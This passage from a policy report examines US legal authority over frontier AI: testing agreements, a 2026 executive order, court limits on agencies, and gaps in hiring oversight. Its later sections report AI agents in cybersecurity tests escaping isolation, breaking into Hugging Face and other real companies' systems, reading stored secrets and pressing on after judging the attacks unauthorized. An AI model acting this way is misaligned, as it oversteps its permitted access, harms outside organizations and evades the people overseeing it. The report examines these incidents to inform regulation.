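The International Emergency Economic Powers Act may give the president broader power, but its reach over AI models is uncertain. It lets the president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency that comes at least partly from abroad. In theory, the president could forbid American developers to sell access overseas until their models had passed a safety evaluation. Biden relied on the Act for a proposed rule that would have made cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when one might be training a dangerous model. But Congress excluded "informational materials" from the Act, and that exclusion might well cover a model's answers. The Supreme Court has since held that the Act does not authorize tariffs. Commerce did not rely on it in June.

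### From testing agreements to the September accord

In August 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. The Trump administration kept the arrangement and renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On May 5, 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI test new models before release (Washington Examiner, *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, 2026).

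By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models. Developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safeguards, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. These versions are useful because safeguards can fail, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what a model can do when they fail. But CAISI had no statutory authority, as The Next Web noted, so it could not require developers to submit a model or stop them from releasing one.

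The White House was already considering something stronger, after Anthropic warned in April about what Mythos could do. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the administration had no authority to require vetting and should build a voluntary system instead. An early draft of the president's order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

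Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. The order creates a risk category, the "covered frontier model", based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models belong in it. Developers can offer the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait much longer.

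The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes officials to require a license or approval for new models. That limit applies only to the section itself, and another clause preserves every power agencies already have by law. Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days later.

Officials finished the detailed framework at the beginning of August and decided not to publish it. The order had classified the tests but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the framework's unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Invited companies reviewed the draft in Washington on August 4 and agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller developers had to guess whether their next model would be covered. In September, CBS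 News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still not public.

After reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the industry for "tremendous self-policing". On September 29 six companies signed an accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, did not sign. The accord made four commitments but gave no dates for them. In October the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to oversee AI policy (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

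The dates came out of a meeting on December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of the six agreed to:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
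| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is the closest the federal government has come to getting independent evaluation of all frontier developers, but so far the companies have only promised to hire auditors. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and each company chooses its own. In Gujarat, auditors chosen by the plants they audited passed most of the plants that were over the pollution limit. Six of the world's largest AI companies are also looking for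 auditors in the same four weeks, in a field with a few hundred full-time specialists.

The accord itself gives the government no way to punish a company that misses a deadline. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive if it could show that the promise mattered to customers.

### What happens when a company wants to release a model

The order, the press reports about the framework and the releases of June 2026 give a fairly clear outline of the process for a very capable model:

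1. The developer asks the government whether its model is a covered frontier model, and the NSA's director decides.
2. If it is covered, the developer gives the government access. The model sits in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
3. The developer and the government settle which customers get the model first.
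4. The developer releases it more widely. The order sets no score that the model must reach and does not require the government to say yes.

Practice has moved away from the text at the last step. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI believed the model was below its own risk threshold, and it said such a process should not become "the long-term default". By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). In September the White House asked the two companies to keep new models from British government testers until American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*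 (2026). Britain's testing institute is better funded than its American counterpart, so the request delayed what may have been the more thorough evaluation.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, calls the approach "de facto licensing". These descriptions seem about right for the largest American developers, but "licensing" suggests a more orderly process than exists. A licensing agency normally has a published standard, a deadline for its decision and some form of appeal. FDA, for example, has a deadline for deciding De Novo requests, and the company knows what evidence to submit. A developer of a frontier model can't look up the threshold, and the order expressly gives it no rights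 enforceable in court.

The government needs no legal basis to ask for a model or to test one that a developer hands over. It would need a statute to forbid a release, and no statute gives it that power over general-purpose models as such. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* found no legal basis for the process beyond government pressure and the developers' likely calculation that resisting would harm them more than complying. Anthropic's 19 days offline show the harm resistance might bring. HSF Kramer likewise puts "voluntary" in quotation marks and describes the framework as resting on the threat of immediate controls. The compulsory part of the system is therefore the export-control letter, which Commerce withdrew before any court had settled whether it was legal.

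A developer could still test how much power the government really has by limiting access to verified Americans, or by publishing its model's weights before any letter arrived. The leading companies have little reason to try, because they want contracts and good relations with the government, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public.

Working this way lets the government act quickly. It responded to Mythos within two months of Anthropic's warning, when Congress had passed nothing and a formal rule would have taken a year or more. It could also relax a restriction within days when it proved too broad. But the same freedom lets officials favor one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, summed up the objection as "No law. No process. No oversight."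 The next president could also drop the arrangement on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's reporting program.

### Who the government's testers answer to

CAISI's role has become less clear as the White House has taken more control. The June order gave the classified tests to the NSA and mentioned Commerce only as an agency to consult. In the fall of 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

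Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 12, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and work under Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to The Information, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier.

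The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared that the White House might alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

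CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It hired and fired a director within days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

No law appears to forbid the new reporting line. Congress never gave the center protected status, and a president may generally tell Commerce Department staff whom to keep informed. The end of published results is probably the more serious loss. When the center published its findings, other researchers could check them, and developers that did badly had to explain themselves to their customers. Now only the government and the developer know how a model performed, and both may have reasons to want the model released.

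The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had established the Super Intelligence Force and asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure the United States kept its lead.

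## How far courts let agencies stretch an old statute

No court has ruled on whether the Commerce Department could lawfully use export controls to take Anthropic's models offline. But courts have decided several cases in which an agency or a president claimed a new power under an old law, and those decisions give a fair idea of how judges would treat a new AI rule.

### What a judge asks

For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, when a company challenged a rule, judges accepted the agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now choose the best reading themselves. The case was a dispute over whether a fisheries agency could make herring boat owners pay for the observers who monitored their boats.

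Agencies keep some discretion under old statutes. Congress can still leave a choice to an agency, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" standards, and judges still mostly defer to agencies on technical facts. An old law can also cover a product its drafters never saw. In March 2025, for example, the Supreme Court rejected a broad challenge to a rule that applied the Gun Control Act of 1968 to kits for assembling guns at home.

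Under the major questions doctrine, judges may also demand clear words from Congress when an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency relied on its power to identify the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. The Supreme Court held that these words did not let the agency force a nationwide shift away from coal. The Court has never set a dollar threshold. It looks at the cost, the breadth of the claimed power and whether the agency has used the statute that way before.

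An agency acting within its powers must still give good reasons for its decisions. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, because the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags.

### Tobacco: nine years from defeat to a new law

In 1996 FDA restricted the sale and advertising of cigarettes and smokeless tobacco to protect people under 18. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". FDA concluded that nicotine was a drug under this definition and that a cigarette was a device for delivering it.

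Tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against FDA in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* The majority relied largely on what would follow if FDA could regulate tobacco. FDA may allow a device on the market only if there is reasonable assurance that it is safe. Because FDA had itself found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, the majority concluded that it would have to ban cigarettes. Yet Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, covering matters such as warning labels, on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. FDA had also told Congress for decades that it had no power to regulate tobacco. The dissenters replied that the statute's words plainly covered nicotine, and that FDA could choose a milder remedy than a ban, which might drive smokers to a black market.

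Congress supplied the power in June 2009 with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The Act created a separate category for tobacco products, rather than calling cigarettes devices, and a test suited to them. FDA may authorize a new product if selling it is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Act forbids FDA to ban all cigarettes, and fees on the industry fund FDA's tobacco regulation. FDA has since refused more than a million applications for flavored e-cigarettes. Some makers argued that FDA had changed its requirements midway, but they did not dispute that it had the power to regulate their products. The Supreme Court largely sided with FDA in 2025.

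A similar problem would arise if FDA declared every general-purpose chatbot a medical device because people ask it about their symptoms. New types of device start in the highest risk class, so chatbots already used by hundreds of millions of people would become illegal to sell until FDA approved or reclassified them. A court would probably conclude, as the Supreme Court did with cigarettes, that Congress did not intend this.

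### Laboratory tests: a device or a service

Some laboratories design and run their own medical tests, such as genetic tests for cancer risk, instead of buying kits. FDA mostly left these tests alone after 1976, when they tended to be simple and local. By 2024, large laboratories were selling complex ones nationwide, and that May FDA issued a rule that treated them all as devices. Papagiannopoulos reports in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that FDA estimated the rule would initially affect about 79,000 tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost between $12.57 billion and $78.99 billion over two decades.

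Judge Sean Jordan of a federal district court in Texas struck down the rule on March 31, 2025. The statute defines a device by listing things such as an "instrument", a "machine" or an "in vitro reagent". Jordan noted that these are all physical objects, and held that a laboratory test is a service professionals perform with such objects. A radiologist uses a device to read an X-ray, but the reading is not a device.

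FDA argued that the chemicals and instruments in a test work together as a "test system", which is a device no matter who puts it together. Jordan answered that on this view almost every medical procedure would count as manufacturing a device. He also pointed out that in 1988 Congress had passed a separate law on laboratories, which another agency enforces. And if FDA was right, laboratories had spent nearly fifty years breaking a law that carries criminal penalties.

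FDA reasonably replied that the 1988 law covers how well a laboratory carries out a test, while device law also covers whether the result is a reliable indicator of the patient's health. No federal agency now checks that second question for most laboratory-developed tests. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 it restored the old wording of its regulation, according to FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests*. Congress has considered several bills on the subject and passed none.

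Jordan did not need the major questions doctrine, because he thought the text was clear enough. Papagiannopoulos suggests that FDA might have won under *Chevron*, and that companies could use the distinction between devices and services to resist FDA's regulation of AI. A hospital that builds its own model to predict sepsis and uses it only on its own patients could argue that it is providing a service, as the laboratories were. A company that sells the model to other hospitals has a weaker case. It could argue that software is not a physical object either, but in 2016 Congress excluded certain kinds of software from the definition of a device, which would have been pointless if the definition covered no software. Other judges are also free to disagree with Jordan.

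### The tariff ruling and emergency powers over AI

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president "regulate" imports in a declared emergency. President Trump read this as a power to set tariffs, and the government collected more than $200 billion from them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 20, 2026) that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them.

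The six justices in the majority disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others relied on the major questions doctrine and rejected an exception to it for emergency laws. Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought that reading the statute in the ordinary way was enough. The three dissenters would have made an exception to the doctrine for foreign affairs.

The Regulatory Review concludes that the major questions doctrine now looks "more tenuous". That seems right for foreign affairs, but less so for a domestic AI rule. All three dissenters had joined the majority in *West Virginia v. EPA*, so a developer challenging a sweeping domestic rule could probably still find six justices willing to apply it.

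The ruling leaves the president some power over AI models. The Supreme Court expressly declined to define the limits of his power to regulate imports, and the Act separately mentions prohibiting transactions and using licenses. An order barring a developer from selling a model to customers in a hostile country would resemble earlier uses of the Act, such as a 2001 order blocking diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone.

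Requiring developers to get a license before releasing a model to Americans would be much harder to defend, because the Act covers only foreign interests. Roberts also objected that no president had used the Act to impose tariffs in almost fifty years, and the same objection would apply to a domestic licensing requirement for software.

### The president's control over commissions

The FTC Act allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two remaining Democrats without alleging any of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* to strike down the protection and overrule a 1935 precedent that had upheld it. The majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues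 companies, and that the Constitution gives this power to the president.

The president can probably now remove members of dozens of other commissions at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). These likely include the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. But on the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld removal protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". *Slaughter* changes little at FDA, whose commissioner the president could already dismiss.

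The FTC still has the same legal powers over AI developers, including the power to demand documents. But a president can now fire commissioners who refuse to drop an investigation of a friendly company or to open one into a critic. The majority answers that voters can hold a president responsible for such decisions but cannot vote out a commissioner.

Congress would also have trouble creating an independent AI commission, because it probably could not protect the members from dismissal if they wrote binding rules or punished developers. The Congressional Research Service points to other ways to limit one party's control, such as quorum or supermajority requirements, though these would slow the commission down. An office that only tested models and published the results might be able to keep protected members, since the Court did not decide whether officials who exercise no executive power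 can be protected from dismissal. It also left open questions about lower-ranking officials, which matters for government testers who report results that the White House dislikes.

### Free speech: licenses and compulsory disclosure

A rule can violate the First Amendment even if Congress clearly authorized it. A developer that had to get permission before publishing a model would call that requirement a prior restraint. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which restrict speech before it occurs.

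Developers would rely on the encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a license. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that his source code was protected speech, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too few safeguards. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, which weakens it as precedent, and the government loosened its rules.

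The government's best reply is that a model's weights tell a computer what to do but people cannot read them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this may make restrictions on weights easier to defend than restrictions on source code. In 2001, a different appeals court used similar reasoning when it accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on posting it because the law was aimed at what the program did.

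That reply is weaker for a model's answers, which people do read. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, but this was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. A licensing law would stand a better chance if it had published criteria, a short deadline and quick court review. The White House's 2026 testing framework, which officials have kept private, would do badly by that standard if it became compulsory.

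Compulsory disclosure raises a different objection, that the government is forcing a company to speak. Since 1985 courts have generally let the government require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are stricter when a company must give opinions. In August 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online companies assess whether their services could expose children to harmful content. The judges treated the reports as compelled speech even though they would have gone to state officials and not to the public.

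A regulator would therefore find it easier to defend in court a demand for a model's score on a fixed test of hacking ability than a demand to assess whether the model might spread harmful ideas. A safety case of the kind proposed for driverless cars contains both facts and judgments, but defenders of requiring one could argue that the judgments concern how a product works, not which opinions people should hear.

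### Four moves, from safest to most exposed

1. **New guidance under a clear power.** FDA could publish advice on testing a chatbot that a company sells to guide patients after surgery. This is the safest move because FDA can already refuse to authorize such a product, and the guidance itself binds nobody. It becomes vulnerable if FDA's reviewers treat the advice as compulsory.

2. **A new device class for an AI product.** FDA could put that chatbot in Class II and write special controls for every later product of the same type. Congress expressly gave FDA this power, and FDA would be acting on evidence about a particular product. The move ranks lower than guidance because the controls bind companies, and because a judge would decide independently whether the chatbot is a device at all, though its advertised medical use would help FDA.

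3. **A testing duty drawn from a general safety clause.** OSHA, which regulates workplace safety, could require outside tests of AI that controls warehouse robots, relying on its duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions". It would have a fair chance, because robots can injure workers and OSHA already requires laboratory approval for electrical equipment. Testing every chatbot that employees use would be a much greater stretch. In January 2022 the Supreme Court held that the same words did not let OSHA impose a vaccine-or-test rule on 84 million workers. On the same day it upheld a vaccine requirement for health care workers under another general clause, partly because the health department had long set infection-control conditions for hospitals that take federal money. The closer a testing duty is to an agency's usual work, the safer it is.

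4. **A license for all frontier models under emergency powers.** This is the most exposed move because a challenger could point to the Act's limit to foreign interests, its exception for informational materials and the lack of any precedent, and could also bring a First Amendment challenge. A president might still get a good deal of use out of such a license before losing. The Supreme Court ruled on the tariffs about a year after Trump imposed the first of them, and small businesses and states had to bring those cases. The largest AI developers have so far preferred to cooperate with the White House.

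## Where existing powers run out

Federal power over a general-purpose AI model varies greatly from one step in its development and use to the next. In a hypothetical example made up of ordinary steps, an American company trains a model, uses it internally for two months, then sells access to it and, a year later, publishes the weights. Meanwhile, a clinic, a maker of cockpit displays, a bank and a seller of hiring software each build a tool on it.

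### One model in seven settings

No agency has to approve a company's training run, and companies no longer have to report one since President Trump ended the reporting program that President Biden had based on the Defense Production Act. The company can then use the finished model on its own code and experiments without telling anyone. The government usually first sees the model when the company prepares to release it. The White House will then probably ask for early access, and the company will probably agree, although no statute requires it to. The same applies if the company publishes the weights, but nobody can withdraw the copies afterwards.

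A clinic might want a tool that sorts patients' messages so that a nurse answers the urgent ones first. FDA must authorize the tool before a vendor can sell it, unless it falls under the 21st Century Cures Act's exclusion for decision support. A clinic that builds the tool for its own patients could also argue, as laboratories did about their own tests, that it is providing a service rather than selling a device.

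If an aircraft maker installs an AI cockpit aid that suggests where to land in bad weather, the FAA has to approve it. If a private pilot runs the same software on a portable tablet, the FAA doesn't certify the software or the tablet. A bank can use the same model to grade loan applicants, and hiring software can use it to score résumés, without a regulator's permission.

| Setting | Can an agency set a risk category? | Can it require a test beforehand? | Can it require an outside tester? | Can it stop the use? |
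|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | No | No | No | Only foreign employees' access, if Commerce's June letter was lawful |
| Public release | The NSA can label the model, if the developer takes part | No, but the White House can ask | Only in an FTC order after a violation | Commerce can cut off foreigners, on the same doubtful basis; the FTC can act against deceptive or unfair practices |
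| Release of weights | As for public release | No, but the White House can ask | No | Doubtful before publication, and too late afterwards |
| Clinic's triage tool | Yes, if it is a device | Yes, if it is a device | FDA normally reviews the maker's own tests | Yes, if it is a device |
| Cockpit aid | Yes, if installed | Yes, if installed | The FAA can make the findings itself | Yes |
| Bank's loan decisions | The bank does this itself | Supervisors could write a rule but have not | Only in an enforcement order | Only after a violation or an unsafe practice |
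| Hiring tool | No | No | No | A court can, after someone proves discrimination |

Agencies have fairly clear authority to require testing before use only for AI in medicine and aviation, and even there they evaluate the finished tool. No agency examines the underlying model that the tools share. If an update made that model misread dates, the triage tool, the loan grades and the résumé scores could all go wrong in the same week. FDA might hear of a faulty device and a bank examiner might find bad data, but neither would be responsible for noticing that the two problems had the same cause.

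Stopping the model itself has the opposite drawback. When Commerce's letter took Anthropic's models offline in June, it also affected companies that had built products on them, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned. A clinic's tool that relied on one of the models could have stopped working that day without FDA having any say.

### Hiring: a law against discrimination but no review

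Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software passes 60 of the men (30%) and 40 of the women (20%) to a recruiter. Under guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978, this is a warning sign because the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, below the usual threshold of four-fifths. The employer is then expected to show that the scores measure something the job requires. But federal agencies don't check these figures before the employer starts using the software, and in most cases they never check them.

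Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to AI hiring tools as it does to any other way of choosing staff, as the National Law Review points out. It forbids both deliberate discrimination and "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking practice screens out one group more than another and the employer cannot show that the job requires it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) investigates complaints and can sue private employers. But Congress let it write only procedural rules under Title VII, so it cannot use that law to make employers test hiring software before using it. The EEOC has broader rulemaking power under the age and disability discrimination laws, but has not used it to require such testing.

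The government has also cut back its existing powers. In January 2025 Trump revoked a 1965 order under which the Labor Department reviewed federal contractors' hiring without waiting for a complaint. The EEOC took down its technical guidance on AI and hiring. That April, Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which required the commission to remove disparate impact from its enforcement work. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that this makes it hard to act against technology that discriminates unintentionally. Résumé-scoring models would probably usually discriminate unintentionally, since few employers would set one up to reject women.

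On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced its opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines violate the Constitution by pressuring employers to discriminate by race. The commission was already planning to rescind parts of the 1978 guidelines. According to Ogletree, the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

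National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion has still left employers unsure whether to keep testing for this kind of bias. They have reason to hesitate, because an employer that tests and finds a gap has created evidence for anyone who sues. If it then adjusts the software to close a racial gap, the government may accuse it of deliberate discrimination.

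That leaves the courts. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that scores and ranks job applicants, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco let the age claim proceed on behalf of job seekers aged 40 and over nationwide (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In January 2026, Workday argued that the age discrimination law doesn't let applicants bring disparate-impact claims. It cited two appeals court decisions and argued that *Loper Bright* was a reason to discard an earlier California ruling that reached the opposite conclusion, according to HR Dive.

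The court's June 2026 ruling on a Workday motion to dismiss was not a final ruling on the merits, Duane Morris notes. More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates, and employers have remained free to use it. An applicant also has to suspect the software before suing, and rejection emails rarely mention it.

### Missing powers, unused powers and missing expertise

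Congress has given no agency the power to act on training, internal use or the release of most models, or to review hiring software before use. The credit-union regulator's lack of power over suppliers is a smaller example. The Institute for Law & AI searched existing law widely for powers over frontier models. One candidate was a section of the Communications Act of 1934 that lets the president, in a declared emergency, shut down certain devices that emit radio waves and could serve as navigational aids. Many data-center computers might technically qualify, but no president has ever used the section, and a court might well refuse to apply it to them.

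In other cases, an agency has a power but does not use it. The clearest example is the EEOC's retreat from disparate impact. Federal law also tells bank supervisors to set safety standards for banks' internal controls and lending, by rule or guideline. They could probably use this power to require banks to validate a generative model that grades borrowers, but they left generative AI out of their April guidance. In 2024 they did join other agencies in issuing a binding rule that requires mortgage lenders to test software for estimating home values, because Congress had ordered such a rule in 2010.

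A new statute that only says an agency "may" act would do little to get unused powers used. Laws that impose the duty directly, like the one on toy testing, are harder to neglect.

The third kind of gap is the shortage of experts and test methods that CSET found at the FAA and expected at other agencies. A statute cannot give the FAA a way to show that a neural network is safe enough to land an airliner by itself.

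Staff cuts since 2025 have made this shortage harder to fix:

- In February 2025 FDA dismissed some of its medical-device reviewers, then asked many of them to come back. In March its parent department announced a cut of about 3,500 jobs at the agency, which it said would spare reviewers and inspectors.
- The FTC's chairman told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to shrink the staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100. In its 2026 Senate testimony, the FTC (2026) was still looking for people with the skills to enforce a new law on intimate images that others post without consent.
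- The EEOC lacked enough commissioners to vote on major policy from January to October 2025.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. It is one of three agencies that the June 2026 order made jointly responsible for setting up classified tests of frontier models, according to the Brennan Center.

Total headcount is a crude measure of an agency's AI expertise, because an agency can lose a thousand people and keep the ten who understand neural networks. But those ten are also the people AI companies most want to hire.

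### Models that broke into real systems during tests

Internal use of a model can harm other companies even though nobody outside the developer has access to it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May and June, when the company was training several research models it did not intend to release. In many training environments, it had given its agents (copies of a model working on tasks) no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. The agents found a way to leave notes in a shared service for installing software, then used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. When heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, the managers who responded did not know how significant it was. They fixed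 the faults they had found, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests.

One of those tests asks a model to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents kept working on them long after a person would have given up. They rebuilt their message board and used it to pool what they learned. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from the unsolved group. They also searched other companies' systems for answers, and some agents continued even after writing in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorized.

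Starting July 10, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. Many agents already had the hidden answer but were trying to satisfy an extra grading check they had read about online. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

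Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. That prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the real systems of three organizations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment of its outside evaluation partner, Irregular, was connected to the internet by mistake.

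The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it recognized that the system was real, but did not stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had considered that this might be the real internet and talked itself out of the idea.
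- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. Its search had also missed some records. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January. In July the company had described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but in September, after assessing all four, it judged the models' behavior misaligned.

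Two more disclosures followed in August. Meta said one of its models had also hacked a real system during testing, according to Axios. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

These events complicate the arguments for independent evaluation and against regulation. An outside evaluator helped uncover the January incident, but several of the break-ins happened in environments that outside evaluators ran. Testers also often switch off a model's usual safeguards. A law that required many more such tests without rules for containing them could cause more break-ins.

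### Which agency could have required safeguards

No federal agency could have ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to isolate these tests properly or to monitor them as they ran. The FDA, the FAA and the bank supervisors had no regulated product to examine. Commerce might have restricted foreigners' access to a model, but that would not have required either company to disconnect a test computer from the internet.

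The White House's testing process comes closest, but it begins only when a developer prepares to share a model with outsiders. OpenAI had no plans to release the research model that drove most of the Hugging Face break-in, so that model might never have entered the process. The framework that officials showed companies in August had no procedure for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios.

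Other laws apply only after an incident, and they fit this one poorly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional break-ins to computers, and prosecutors would struggle to show that OpenAI intended one. The SEC requires listed companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, but OpenAI and Anthropic were still private. The FTC has treated poor data security as an unfair practice, and most of those cases ended in settlements that required better security and outside audits, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. But in this incident the injury fell mainly on other businesses, not consumers.

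The developers may not even have had a legal duty to report what happened. California, New York and Illinois have laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", a definition that matters federally because a leading House draft borrows from these laws. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, worked through the definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies only if all of these are true:

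- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior.
- It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought that the first two conditions were arguable and that the third was the hardest to meet, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. They also objected that officials would often need a report to know whether the conditions were met. The Environmental Protection Agency had a similar problem with chemicals before 2016.

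A useful law would have to cover models before release and require reports of near misses. If OpenAI had been required to report what its team saw in late May, an agency would have had about six weeks' warning before the attack on Hugging Face. But officials would still have had to recognize its significance, which OpenAI's own managers missed. Arnold and Llerena suggest investigative powers for officials and periodic reports on unreleased models, which would let companies deal with an emergency before explaining it. They also warn that companies required to report only what their risk assessments find have a reason to assess less carefully, unless the law sets minimum requirements for the assessments.

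### Existing agencies, a new law or voluntary rules

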